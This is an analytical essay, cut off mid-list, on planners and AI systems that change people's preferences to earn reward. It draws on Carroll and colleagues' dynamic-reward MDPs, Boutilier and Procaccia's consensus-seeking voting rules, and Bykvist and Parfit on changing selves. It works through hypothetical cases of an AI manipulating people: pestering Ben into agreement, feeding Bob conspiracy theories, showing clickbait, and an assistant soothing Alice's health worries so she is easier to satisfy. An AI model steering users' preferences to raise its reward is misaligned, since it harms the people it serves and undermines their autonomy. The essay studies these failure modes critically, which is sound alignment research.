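Setting γ to 0 removes the planner's foresight. While Ann and Ben disagree, all picks are then equally good for the planner, so there is no influence incentive, though it might still pick z by chance. If the process instead lasts for a fixed number of periods H and the planner does not discount, z followed by x earns H − 1, so two periods are enough to bring the incentive back.

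Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons. Suppose that preferences can take two forms, that they change only if the planner takes a particular action, and that they cannot change back. Suppose also that outcomes are certain and that the preferences held in each period determine that period's reward. If the planner can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than is possible without it, every optimal policy brings about the change once the horizon is long enough. The example of Ann and Ben meets these conditions when z is certain to work, with a long-run average of 1 after the change and 0 without it.

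A short-sighted planner takes no account of people's later preferences, so it does not steer people, but it may carelessly influence them a great deal. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a website can show its users clickbait, which gets a better response today but leaves them disillusioned with the site. A planner shows the clickbait if it considers only today's reward, but not if it looks further ahead. A short-sighted advocacy group might likewise run an inflammatory campaign that everyone supports this month, even if it divides the members for the following year.

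We could remove the dependence on later preferences by judging every pick by the starting profile. Ann and Ben start with different first choices, so the planner would never earn anything from any pick, including z. But any agreement they later reached by themselves would not count either. The planner could also still influence them. Suppose that both rank x first at the start and that picking x once puts them both off it for good. The planner would go on picking x forever, earning 10 in total for an agreement that ended after the first period. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem for one person, where a planner that serves only the initial preferences can lead the person into a life they come to dislike.

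The remaining approach is to prohibit some policies. A rule against choosing anything that everyone ranks below some other option would stop the planner from using z, but not from wearing Ben down with campaigns for x. A stricter rule would allow only policies that let preferences evolve naturally. When campaigns persuade people gradually, any campaign for x or y might change someone's mind, so the planner would have to run no campaign, which is the option both people rank last. Carroll and colleagues also find this rule very conservative. In most of their examples, the inaction policy is the only one that remains optimal when the planner may not influence anyone.

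### Agreement found and agreement produced

One might reply that agreement is valuable in itself, so there is nothing wrong with rewarding a planner for bringing it about. Boutilier and Procaccia, who speak openly of steering society towards consensus, point out that criminal juries in many jurisdictions must reach a unanimous verdict, and that unanimity makes systems of cooperating agents robust to failures. Ann and Ben might also prefer working together on one campaign to years of arguing.

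Much of this is true, but agreement can be valuable for different reasons. It lets people act together. Ann and Ben can run a better campaign for x if both believe in it, and for that it may not matter how Ben came to believe in it. Agreement can also be evidence, as when twelve jurors hear a case and reach the same verdict. If the judge had kept them locked up without food until the last one gave in, their verdict would be much weaker evidence about the defendant. Similarly, politicians may take notice of a petition because it shows what many people care about. They would have less reason to do so if they knew that the organisers had chosen the cause because they could quickly talk people into it.

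The definition of natural evolution separates two kinds of agreement. Agreement is *found* when it would have existed if the planner had done nothing, and *produced* when it exists because of the planner's picks. An agreement reward is the same for both. The planner gets a reward of 1 for picking x on Monday whether Ben changed his mind over a weekend of reading or because the planner picked z.

A cleverer rule for combining preferences would not solve this. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a facilitator wants to know what a group would choose if its members did not influence one another, but sees only utilities that this influence has already distorted. The paper calls a rule for combining utilities *groupthink-proof* if it picks the same option from the distorted utilities as from the undistorted ones, whatever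 the pattern of influence. It shows that such a rule can only produce a trivial consensus, an option that everyone ranked first before any influence. The rule therefore cannot help people who start out disagreeing.

The paper is about members who influence each other, not about a planner, and it assumes that each person has a true utility apart from that influence. That assumption is open to doubt, but the difficulty the paper describes also arises for Ann and Ben. After z, both rank x first and y second. They would have the same rankings if they had always agreed, so a rule based only on the current profile must give the same result for both histories. Influence can also make a good option look bad. Option y was Ben's favourite and Pareto optimal before z, but it is no longer Pareto optimal because both people now prefer x.

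A planner could instead be rewarded only for agreement that would exist without its influence. Carroll and colleagues discuss an objective of this type, which judges each period by the preferences people would have had under the inaction policy. Ann and Ben would have gone on disagreeing under that policy, so the planner would earn nothing for z or for a series of campaigns for x. However, the planner would have to estimate preferences that nobody ever holds. It could also still influence people as a side effect, as it could when it judged every pick by the starting profile, and it would earn nothing for changing someone's mind for the better.

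### Persuasion by good reasons

Agreement produced by changing people's minds can be legitimate. Teachers and therapists change people's minds, and Carroll and colleagues note that this can be the main point of an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot. Perhaps Ben comes round to Ann's cause because the campaign for it taught him things he did not know. His being easier to persuade than Ann may even be a good sign. If the evidence favours x, we should expect more people to move from y to x than from x to y, and a planner that backs the more persuasive campaign would tend to back the better cause.

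This defence works only if people give way because of the quality of the reasons. They also give way because they are tired, because they trust the speaker, or because they don't want to be the last one holding out. A probability of 0.2 is compatible with any of these. Carroll and colleagues show the limits of the mathematics with two stories. In one, a system exposes Bob to conspiracy theories. He objects at first, but once he believes them he wants more. In the other, an AI trainer urges Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to exercise. She objects at first, but once she has more energy she wants the trainer to keep urging her. Many people would want to protect Bob and encourage Diana, but the states, actions, probabilities and rewards are identical in both stories, so no general objective that depends only on those quantities can do both.

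Carroll and colleagues report that Paul and Sunstein hold a nudge to be legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing how the person judges, and suggests that people should approve both before and after. Ben's case shows why approval beforehand matters. Once he has Ann's ranking, he is glad to be getting x in every period. Before the change, he would have seen z followed by x forever as worse than x forever, because it wastes a period on z. He would have seen it as worse still than y forever.

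Asking beforehand can also rule out too much. Before a debate, Ben prefers y to x, so he might reject x even if he would have accepted it after hearing the arguments. But he could still agree to the debate without knowing which side would win, and refuse to let anyone wear him down. His ranking of x, y and z does not include this preference about how his preferences change, so a planner given only the profile cannot take it into account.

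A reward for agreement would give the planner no reason to respect that preference even if the planner knew about it. Suppose the planner can promote x in two ways. It can hold honest debates, each of which converts Ben with probability 0.2, or it can pester him until he gives in, which works with probability 0.5 per attempt. With γ at 0.9, the debates are worth 6.43 and the pestering 8.18, so the planner will pester him. It will argue honestly only if that is the quickest way to change Ben's mind.

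## Familiar voting rules as ways of nudging a group toward consensus

Boutilier and Procaccia describe a way people can respond to a planner's picks under which a planner that wants agreement does best by following an ordinary voting rule, rather than by starting with something everyone dislikes. The rule may be *plurality*, under which the alternative with the most first places wins, or *Borda*, which also gives points for lower places. Their result builds on an older idea about what voting rules measure.

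### Closeness to unanimity

When everyone ranks the same alternative first, there is little doubt that it should win. *Distance rationalizability* extends this to groups that disagree. A voting rule is distance rationalizable if it always picks the alternative whose unanimous victory is closest to the current profile. To apply such a rule, one counts, for each alternative, the changes needed for everyone to rank it first, and picks the alternative that needs the fewest. Boutilier and Procaccia trace the idea to Charles Dodgson, the nineteenth-century mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll.

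The winner depends on how we measure change. The *Hamming distance* between two profiles is the number of people whose rankings differ, no matter by how much. The *swap distance* is the number of times one has to swap two neighbouring alternatives in somebody's ranking to turn one profile into the other.

Suppose three voters rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x. For x to win unanimously, two voters have to change their rankings, while y needs three to change and z needs all five. So x is closest to a unanimous win under Hamming distance. Swap distance instead counts swaps of adjacent alternatives. The two voters who don't rank x first rank it last, so each needs two swaps to move it to the top, four in total. The three who don't rank y first rank it second, so y needs only three. Since z needs eight, y is closest under swap distance.

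The same reasoning works for any profile. If k of n voters rank x first, the Hamming distance to unanimity on x is n − k, so the alternative with the most first places, the plurality winner, is closest. For swaps, if a voter ranks x in position r among m alternatives, moving x to the top takes r − 1 swaps, and x earns m − r Borda points. These add up to m − 1 for every voter, so the Borda score of x is n(m − 1) minus the total number of swaps. This formula appears in *Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules* (2016). In the example, the Borda scores are 10 − 4 = 6 for x, 10 − 3 = 7 for y and 10 − 8 = 2 for z.

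One can also vary the kind of consensus. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) lists four well-known rules in this way, and the last column gives their winners for the five voters:

| Rule | Consensus | Distance | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | everyone ranks the same alternative first | Hamming | x |
| Borda | everyone ranks the same alternative first | swap | y |
| Kemeny | everyone has the same ranking | swap | x |
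| Dodgson | there is a Condorcet winner | swap | x |

The idea explains very little unless the distance is restricted. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, recount a 1986 theorem by Campbell and Nitzan implying that practically every rule that respects unanimity minimises some distance to unanimity. One can, for instance, define the distance between two elections by comparing their outcomes instead of their ballots, but *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) criticises this for making the concept somewhat trivial.

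Elkind and colleagues therefore focus on *votewise* distances, which measure how far apart two individual rankings are and then combine the results across voters, for example by adding them up. Hamming and swap distance are both votewise. The restriction excludes some rules that people use, such as the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Its winner does not minimise any reasonable votewise distance to any of the four usual kinds of consensus.

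### From distance to persuasion

The changes counted so far are hypothetical, since nobody has to change their mind for y to win a Borda election. But the same count can measure how much work a persuader has to do. *Distance rationalization of social rules* (2016) points out that Hamming distance can be interpreted as the number of voters somebody would have to bribe. Boutilier and Procaccia interpret distance as what is lost by waiting for people to agree, and build a social choice MDP in which distance equals that loss.

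Its reward is the *plurality reward*, the number of people who currently rank the chosen alternative first. Unlike a reward for unanimity, it gives the planner some credit for each of these people even when others disagree. Boutilier and Procaccia also find it easier to analyse, because they can calculate each voter's contribution separately.

When the planner picks x, people who already rank x first keep their rankings. Everyone else either keeps their ranking or moves to the nearest ranking with x on top. Let d be the distance to that nearest ranking, and p the probability that the person moves:

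p = (1/γ) × (1/d − (1 − γ))

The formula makes the expected cost of winning a person over equal to d. Suppose the planner keeps picking x. Until the person comes round, the planner misses a reward of 1 in each period. If C is the expected discounted loss, the planner loses 1 now and, with probability 1 − p, faces the same loss again from the next period on:

C = 1 + γ(1 − p)C

It follows that C = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Setting C equal to d and solving for p gives the formula. At γ = 0.9, someone at distance 1 moves with certainty, and someone at distance 2 moves with probability 4/9.

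The formula requires γ > 1 − 1/D, where D is the largest distance between any two rankings. With three alternatives, the largest swap distance is 3, so γ must exceed 2/3. The planner would lose 1/(1 − γ) on a person who never came to agree, or 10 at γ = 0.9, so the planner must lose less than that on a person who sometimes does.

If all n people ranked x first from the start, the planner would earn n/(1 − γ) by always picking x. Otherwise it loses d for each person, so always picking x has this value:

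n/(1 − γ) − total distance to unanimity on x

The closest alternative therefore has the highest value. Boutilier and Procaccia prove that no policy can do better, even by switching between alternatives. For every distance between rankings, if γ meets the condition, there is a social choice MDP whose optimal policies are exactly the voting rules that minimise the total distance to unanimity, however those rules break ties.

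For the five voters at γ = 0.9, n/(1 − γ) is 50, and the values are:

| Planner always picks | Hamming distance | Value | Swap distance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 48 | 4 | 46 |
| y | 3 | 47 | 3 | 47 |
| z | 5 | 45 | 8 | 42 |

The two value columns differ in how voters respond to the planner's pick. In the Hamming version, everyone adopts the pick after one period, whatever it is. The planner then earns 5 in every later period, so only the first period matters, when x satisfies three people and y satisfies two. In the swap version, people accept an alternative sooner if they already rank it highly. The three who prefer x rank y second and accept it after one period, while the two who prefer y rank x last and take 2.25 periods on average to accept it.

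In the swap version, the planner is steering the group. It passes over the majority's first choice, which is also the Condorcet winner, and gives up a reward of 1 in the first period because y will unite the group sooner. If the voters responded in the same way but γ were below 0.6, the planner would pick x.

### Why the planner does not take a detour

At γ = 0.9, starting with y yields 47. The planner could instead start with x, which satisfies more people at first, and switch to y if neither of the other two voters has changed their mind, but this yields less, about 46.28.

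The general reason is that, in this model, picking an alternative can increase the number of first places only for that alternative. Suppose a is closest to unanimity and the planner picks it. Whenever a person comes to rank a first, the total distance for a falls by that person's whole distance from a. The total for a rival cannot fall by more than this, because going to the rival by way of a is never shorter than going there directly. So a is still the closest alternative in the next period, and the planner has no reason to switch. Boutilier and Procaccia note that the planner could pick once and then leave the winner in place while people come to rank it first.

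With Hamming or swap distance, the optimal policy is also Pareto optimal without any added constraint, meaning that the planner never picks an alternative that everyone ranks below some other. If everyone ranks a above b, then moving a to the top of any person's ranking takes fewer swaps than moving b there. Under Hamming distance, choosing b would require changing everyone's ranking, because nobody ranks b first. Choosing an alternative that somebody already ranks first would require fewer changes.

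The theorem also allows stranger distances for which this protection fails. Suppose one voter ranks y, z, x and another ranks z, y, x. Let the distance between opposite rankings be 1, and the distance between any other two different rankings be 3. Picking x reverses both rankings in one period, so at γ = 0.9 it is worth 20 − 2 = 18, while picking y or z is worth 17. The planner therefore picks x, which both voters initially rank last, and keeps picking it.

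Such cases cannot arise if a person's distance from unanimity on an alternative is never greater for one they rank higher than for one they rank lower. Elkind and colleagues call such a distance *rank-monotone*. Applied to persuasion, this means that people are at least as easy to win over to an alternative they rank higher as to one they rank lower.

### When picking one thing builds support for another

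Picking a less popular alternative first can increase the total reward if it builds support for another alternative. With the same five voters and plurality reward, suppose that picking x or y changes nobody's mind, but picking z makes the two voters who prefer y put x first, as the failed campaign did with Ben. At γ = 0.9, always picking y earns a discounted total of 20, and always picking x earns 30. Picking z once and then x forever earns nothing in the first period and 5 in each later period, for a discounted total of 45.

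The planner therefore starts with z, although all five voters rank it below y. Rewarding the planner for each satisfied voter does not prevent this, just as a partial reward did not stop a patient planner from picking z for Ann and Ben. The reward is the same as in Boutilier and Procaccia's theorem, and only the way people respond is different.

Kulkarni and Neth might not object to the detour. They argue that Pareto optimality may be a compelling requirement for sequential voting but not for a planner maximising long-run welfare, since an option that everyone likes less today may lead to a much better future. This is convincing when the later reward reflects better lives, as when a group puts up with unpopular repairs to get a safer building. It is less convincing for these five voters, because the planner's reward rises only after two of them have stopped favouring y.

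Picking one alternative can build support for another. On the recommendation website that Parkes and Procaccia describe, a recommended product can also fall in a user's ranking, and if it was the user's favourite, their second choice takes its place. A website that wants all its users to settle on x could therefore recommend y to people who prefer y but whom it expects to be disappointed by it. These recommendations would not look suspicious, because they match what the users already prefer.

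### Skipping the compromise

A planner can also steer people in a lopsided way when people only move toward its picks. Mukherjee (2026), in *Geometric comparisons of electoral rules under feedback*, places voters and policies in a space of political positions and lets each voter move part of the way toward the winning policy. In one example, two camps are at −1 and 1 on a line. A voter at distance d from the winning policy moves a fraction 1/5 + d/10 of the way toward it, so distant voters move a larger fraction.

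If the compromise at 0 wins, both camps move 0.3 and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.4. If the policy at 1 wins, the right-hand camp stays where it is, the left-hand camp moves 0.8, and the gap shrinks to 1.2. A planner who wants the least disagreement in the next round therefore picks one camp's position. Of the policies between the two camps, the midpoint reduces disagreement the least.

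Requiring Pareto optimality would not rule out either extreme, since each is one camp's favourite. Both leave the same disagreement whatever the sizes of the camps, so the planner has no reason to spare the larger camp from moving. Mukherjee notes that tossing a fair coin between the extremes would give both camps the same expected movement per person.

This result also depends on how people respond. If every voter moved the same fraction of the way toward the chosen policy, every policy would leave the same amount of disagreement. If distant voters moved a smaller fraction than near ones, the compromise would leave less disagreement than either extreme.

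### How far the theorem justifies these rules

Boutilier and Procaccia offer their theorem as another rationale for distance rationalizable rules. But it supports plurality and Borda equally well, because for each rule it assumes voters whose responses suit that rule. They extend the result to every rule that gives points for places in a ranking, provided first place earns more than second, so the theorem cannot show which of these rules is best. It does connect the choice to the factual question of whether people are harder to win over to a third choice than to a second. If they are, a planner with this reward has a reason to prefer something like Borda to plurality.

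Even then, the exact rule depends on probabilities that Boutilier and Procaccia chose to fit the distance. They acknowledge that critics may object to dynamics this specific, and they call their results a proof of concept. They suggest that designers could build software agents that respond in the required way. But human voters would all have to follow the same formula, which is unlikely when some people are much more stubborn than others.

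The formula also makes people's responses depend on the planner's patience, although people do not change their minds faster because the planner cares more about the future. A voter two swaps away from x has to come round with probability 0.29 if γ is 0.7, but with probability 0.49 if γ is 0.99. If we keep the probabilities from the swap example, 1 and 4/9, and raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99, the planner's loss from a voter who ranks the winner third rises from 2 to 2.22, while the loss from one who ranks it second stays at 1. The optimal policy then penalises third places slightly more than Borda does.

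The theorem also does not cover the reward for picking a Condorcet winner that Parkes and Procaccia proposed for MoveOn. One can check unanimity by asking each person separately whether they rank x first, but whether x is a Condorcet winner depends on everyone's rankings together. For this reason, Boutilier and Procaccia expect that it would be difficult to extend the theorem to majority or Condorcet consensus.

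The plurality reward also counts people the planner has won over the same as people who preferred the winner from the start. In the swap example, y is worth 47, and 27 of that comes from the three voters who originally preferred x. If the planner counted only voters' original first choices, always picking x would be worth 30 and always picking y only 20. Whether those three voters are worse off with y depends on whether we judge by their old preferences or their new ones.

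## One person as a sequence of selves: whose judgement counts

Choosing between old and new preferences is no easier when both belong to the same person. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse if she ever requests unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both instructions come from Alice, so the assistant overrules her whichever it follows. The assistant may even have caused the conflict. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her health worries because she is easier to satisfy without them.

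### How far a person resembles a group

Much like two voters, the two Alices rank the same options differently, and there is no neutral third Alice to settle the matter. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes the comparison literally in a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. On this view, people deciding whether to become parents are choosing for a collective of their past, present and future selves. Future selves get a say because the decision affects them, and past selves get one because they may have made sacrifices that put the present self where it is.

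Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives a reason to take the comparison seriously. He holds that being the same person over time is only a matter of physical and psychological continuity, which comes in degrees. A woman of seventy may share few memories, plans or traits with the girl she was at ten. The weaker the connection, the less a person deserves for what an earlier self did, and the less that self's commitments bind them. If this is right, Alice's old request should count for less the more she has changed since making it.

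The comparison fails where the planner's choices decide which selves come to exist. *The Varieties of Prudence* (2024) likens the most momentous personal choices to the *non-identity problem*, a puzzle in ethics about choices that determine who will be born. If a child has a life worth living, and any other choice would have led to a different child, it is hard to say the choice harmed this one. Likewise, the contented banker who once wanted to be a musician can hardly complain about having taken the job, since this self would not exist without it.

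The planner also decides how long each self lasts, and can give the musician one year and the banker forty. This is like letting an election official create voters and decide how many ballots each one gets. Selves exist one at a time, so they cannot negotiate a compromise. The planner can ask the present self what it wants, but has to guess what the others would say.

### A model with several judges

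Carroll and colleagues describe such situations with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- a set S of states of the outside world
- a set Θ of selves, each written θ
- a set A of actions
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next self
- a reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) for each self, which says how that self judges moving from s to s′ by action a

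In a social choice MDP, the preferences are part of the state, and a single reward function scores each pick given the current profile. In a DR-MDP, every self can judge every event, including events that happen when that self does not exist. For example, the Alice who wants to be healthy can judge the fast food that a later Alice will order. Carroll and colleagues considered adding θ to the state of an ordinary MDP instead. They argue that this either commits the planner to the judgement of whichever self is present or leaves open whose judgement to use.

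Carroll and colleagues call the selves "cognitive states" and include anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as beliefs and moods. This is broader than what most people mean by preferences, since someone who turns down a second breakfast because they are full has hardly changed their values. Carroll and colleagues agree that fullness and new information should generally not count as changes in preferences, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate out such factors when inferring what people want from their behaviour.

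A policy is optimal for a self if no other policy has a higher expected total reward when that self judges every period. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal for all the *reachable* selves, those that could occur under some policy.

The story of Bob and the conspiracy theories is ambiguous in this sense. In each period, the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a believer in the next period, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. The two Bobs judge the actions as follows:

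| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Believing Bob | 100 | −100 |

Each Bob uses his own row to score every period, including those when he is the other Bob, and no policy is best for both. Over five periods, original Bob scores constant exposure at −500 and inaction at 50, while believing Bob scores them at 500 and −500.

To find an optimal policy, someone has to choose a rule U that assigns a number to each complete history of events, actions and selves. Carroll and colleagues prove that the problem then becomes an ordinary MDP. The modeller includes the history in the state and sets the reward to zero until the end, when the reward is U. The remaining calculation is routine, so the only disagreement is over which U to choose.

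### Five answers to the question of who judges

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, five of which differ mainly in whose judgement they use. Number the periods from 0 to H − 1. Let θ(t) be the self in period t and θ(H) the self who is left at the end, and write r(t; θ) for how self θ judges what happens in period t. Let pₜ(θ) be the probability that the person would be self θ in period t if the planner did nothing. The planner maximises the expected value of one of these totals:

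| Whose judgement | Total |
|---|---|
| The self of the moment | Σₜ r(t; θ(t)) |
| The initial self | Σₜ r(t; θ(0)) |
| The final self | Σₜ r(t; θ(H)) |
| The selves who would have existed without influence | Σₜ [ sum over all θ of pₜ(θ) × r(t; θ) ] |
| One privileged self | Σₜ r(t; θ\*) |

The case for letting the self of the moment judge each period is that this self lives through it. A planner using this rule turns Bob into a believer if there are at least three periods. Original Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but believing Bob scores each later one at 100. Over three periods the total is 100, compared with 30 for inaction. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come close to this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants when clicking.

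People often judge their lives better in hindsight, which is a reason to use the final self's judgement. But under this rule the planner can choose which self judges its actions. Even with a single period, it shows Bob the conspiracy theories, because he then becomes a believer who scores the exposure at 100, while the original Bob would have scored inaction at only 10.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), Krister Bykvist raises a related difficulty with letting a person's actual preferences decide which life is best. He imagines a philosopher who can either teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life they choose. If actual preferences decide, whichever life they choose is the best one for them, so they would have to know what they were going to do before they could work out what to do. A planner serving the final self avoids this circle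 by comparing the possible final selves and producing the one who will give the highest score.

Judging by the selves who would have existed without influence removes this choice of judge. Bob would have stayed as he was, so the planner leaves him alone. Unlike the initial-self rule, it also allows for people growing up or changing their minds on their own.

The remaining rule privileges one self, θ\*, throughout. This self could be one who exists at some point or an idealised one. As examples of idealised selves, Carroll and colleagues mention Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", and the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observers, who would have to know everything. Nobody can consult an idealised self. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) discusses a "One True Utility" solution among the existing answers to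 the problem. The privileged self cannot be identified from the mathematics alone, since the numbers for Bob are the same as those for Diana and her trainer.

### Why serving the initial self can fail

A planner that considers only the initial self can still have a reason to influence people, even though their later preferences do not affect its total. It has no reason to influence original Bob, but if Bob is already a believer when the planner starts, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses his belief, the planner will restore it, although by then he will hate the idea. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again from time to time what he wants would not necessarily help, because as long as the planner keeps him a believer, he will keep asking for more.

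The planner can also influence a person's preferences by preventing the experiences that would change them. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a person comes to enjoy a task more each time they do it. At first, the person likes carrying plates and has no interest in onions. A robot that serves this initial preference has a reason to stop the person from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when using onions would improve the team's score, because the person might come to like it.

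Serving the initial self can also push a person away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life and value each period of it at −10.

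Suppose that ambitious Derek scores each period as a poet at 10 and that both Dereks score periods without poetry at 0. With encouragement, Derek becomes a poet in the next period and remains one. Without it, he returns to his old life and ambition. Over five periods, constant encouragement gives him one period without poetry and four as a poet. Ambitious Derek scores this at 40 and the poet scores it at −40. A planner serving the initial self therefore makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, to satisfy an ambition that he loses when he becomes a poet.

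A planner who counts the self of the moment leaves Derek alone, because encouragement would bring the total down to −40. Without influence Derek would have stayed ambitious, so a planner who counts the uninfluenced selves encourages him throughout. The final-self rule has the oddest result, because the planner encourages Derek for four periods and stops in the fifth, so that he gives up poetry, recovers his ambition and looks back with approval on the years he hated.

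Carroll and colleagues' other example, which they admit is less plausible, concerns a man who aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. He scores his days at −1. To get him to drink two units, an assistant makes him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. His initial self would score the result at 0, because he now drinks the amount he originally wanted to. But he now scores it at −5, because he falls short of his new target and is anxious as well.

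Whether the planner wrongs Derek depends partly on what sort of desire his ambition is. Bykvist, drawing on Parfit, notes that some desires are conditional on lasting. Many people, for example, want to be married only if they will still want it once they are. But someone with an ideal of honesty can want to be honest in the future even if they will have stopped caring about honesty by then. If Derek's ambition is conditional, he should withdraw it once he learns that he would hate being a poet, and the score of 10 is a mistake. If it is an ideal, he may want the poet's life anyway. The planner cannot tell from the score alone which sort of desire Derek has.

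### How far ahead the planner looks

A planner's *horizon* is the number of periods it takes into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, a longer horizon gives the planner time for kinds of influence that take many steps. It can also make influence worthwhile even if it lowers reward at first. For example, under the rule of the self of the moment, the planner turns Bob into a believer only if its horizon is longer than two periods. Heavy discounting has an effect similar to a short horizon. If the process never ends, the same planner turns Bob into a believer only if the discount factor γ is above 0.55. This fits their theorem that influence which raises the long-run average reward becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

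A longer horizon can also reveal harms that a short one hides, such as users' disillusionment with a website that shows them clickbait. Suppose the website can show either news or clickbait in each period. A trusting user scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8. After one period of clickbait, the user permanently loses trust and scores news at 2 and clickbait at 0. A planner that considers one period at a time shows clickbait first and news afterwards, for a total of 26 over ten periods. Showing news throughout would total 50.

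A planner that considers all ten periods does even better by showing news for nine periods and clickbait in the tenth, for a total of 53, because the user's disillusionment comes too late to lower the total. A planner that always looks two periods ahead, with no final period, always shows news. The initial-self rule does badly here at any horizon, because it scores every period by the judgement of the trusting user, who rates clickbait above news. The planner therefore keeps showing clickbait long after the user has come to dislike it.

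According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that the same change could let a system discover ways to addict users that a system with a short horizon would not find. Influence can also become less attractive as the horizon grows. In one of their constructed examples, the planner must commit at the start to either inaction, worth 1 per period, or influence, worth −10 in each of the first two periods, then 9 in the third and 1 less in each period after that. Influence is optimal only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 periods.

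A system's horizon can be hard to identify. A website might choose each video without planning ahead, by predicting how long the user will stay if they see it next. But that prediction depends on which videos come later, and the website regularly retrains its predictions on the results of its own choices. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the same policy as explicit long-term planning.

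The rules lead to these policies in the three stories, with enough periods for Bob's exposure to pay off:

| Whose judgement | Bob | Derek | Website user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self of the moment | conspiracy theories | leave alone | news, then clickbait in the last period |
| Initial self | leave alone | encourage | clickbait |
| Final self | conspiracy theories | encourage, then stop in the last period | news |
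| Uninfluenced selves | leave alone | encourage | clickbait |

By Carroll and colleagues' rough verdicts on these policies, each of the four rules fails in at least one story. Privileging a single self can give an acceptable result in all three, but only if someone picks the right self each time: Bob before he saw any conspiracy theories, Derek after he became a poet, and the user after losing trust in the website. The best judge is an earlier self in one story and a later self in the other two, so no rule based only on when a self exists would work in all three.

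### Three choices behind every rule

Any rule for combining the judgements of different selves must specify what each self evaluates, which selves count, and how to combine their evaluations. Philosophers faced these choices long before anyone wrote them as reward functions. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, held that whether a person has lived prudently depends on that person's own concept of the good, and met the difficulty that this concept changes over time.

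Each self can judge only the periods in which it exists (*moment-by-moment evaluation*) or the entire sequence of events (*whole-life evaluation*). The difference can matter even when the selves agree. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. But a planner that adds up moment-by-moment scores chooses influence in every period except the last, because influence puts and keeps the person in the state where both options score higher. Over three periods, this policy scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for constant inaction. If each self judged all three periods, both would score the policy 10 points below constant inaction.

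Carroll and colleagues think the planner should respect what the selves agree on. Bykvist reaches the opposite conclusion about a case with the same structure, in which someone can lead one of two lives. If they led the first life, they would score it at 0 and the second at −2. If they led the second, they would score the first at 8 and the second at 6. They would prefer the first life whichever they led, but they would be indifferent to it while leading it and glad of the second while leading that. Bykvist concludes that the second life is better for them.

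This disagreement depends largely on whether we can compare scores between selves. Bykvist has a good case if a 6 from one self means more satisfaction than a 0 from another. But if each self has its own scale, only the order of its scores is meaningful, and the order is the same for both. Bykvist doesn't need full comparability here, only the claim that being glad of one's life is better than being indifferent to it.

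A rule may count the judgements of only the *realised* selves, those who occur on the path taken, or of all reachable selves. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist considers someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single. The paper's main lesson is that how you would feel about a life if you did not lead it is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do. Each possible self should judge only the life it would lead, and the person should compare those judgements.

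Numbers from Bykvist's later paper show what this excludes. They fit the choice between Sweden and Oxford:

| | Judges the fiddler's life | Judges the philosopher's life |
|---|---|---|
| The fiddler | 0 | −2 |
| The philosopher | 6 | 8 |

Counting every reachable self means adding up each column, which gives 6 for both lives. Bykvist counts only the diagonal from top left to bottom right and prefers the philosopher's life, by 8 to 0. Counting every reachable self has stranger results when the self who leads one life would rate both lives at −20 and the self who leads the other would rate both at 20. Each column then adds up to 0, which makes the two lives equally good, even though the person would hate living one and love living the other.

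Bykvist's rule gives a sensible answer for Derek, since the poet dislikes his life and ambitious Derek is indifferent to his own. It is less reassuring for Bob. If we set aside his first period, believing Bob scores his life at 100 per period and original Bob scores his at 10, so the rule ranks the believer's life higher. Bykvist could reply that the rule applies only to preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and that Bob's new ones are not. But then the exclusion protects Bob rather than the comparison of scores, and someone has to decide which preferences qualify.

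We also cannot simply set aside Bob's first period, in which he objects to what the planner is doing. Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout a life, and says that the theory does not settle conflicts between attitudes held at different times. A planner in a DR-MDP has to deal with those conflicts.

**How to combine the evaluations.** One can add the scores, perhaps with weights as Pettigrew proposes, multiply them, look only at the lowest, or require agreement. Even agreement can cause trouble. Bykvist considers the principle that one life is better than another if the person would prefer it whichever of the two they led. With three possible lives, the selves might have these rankings:

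- in life 1, the person ranks the lives 3, 1, 2
- in life 2, the person ranks them 1, 2, 3
- in life 3, the person ranks them 2, 3, 1

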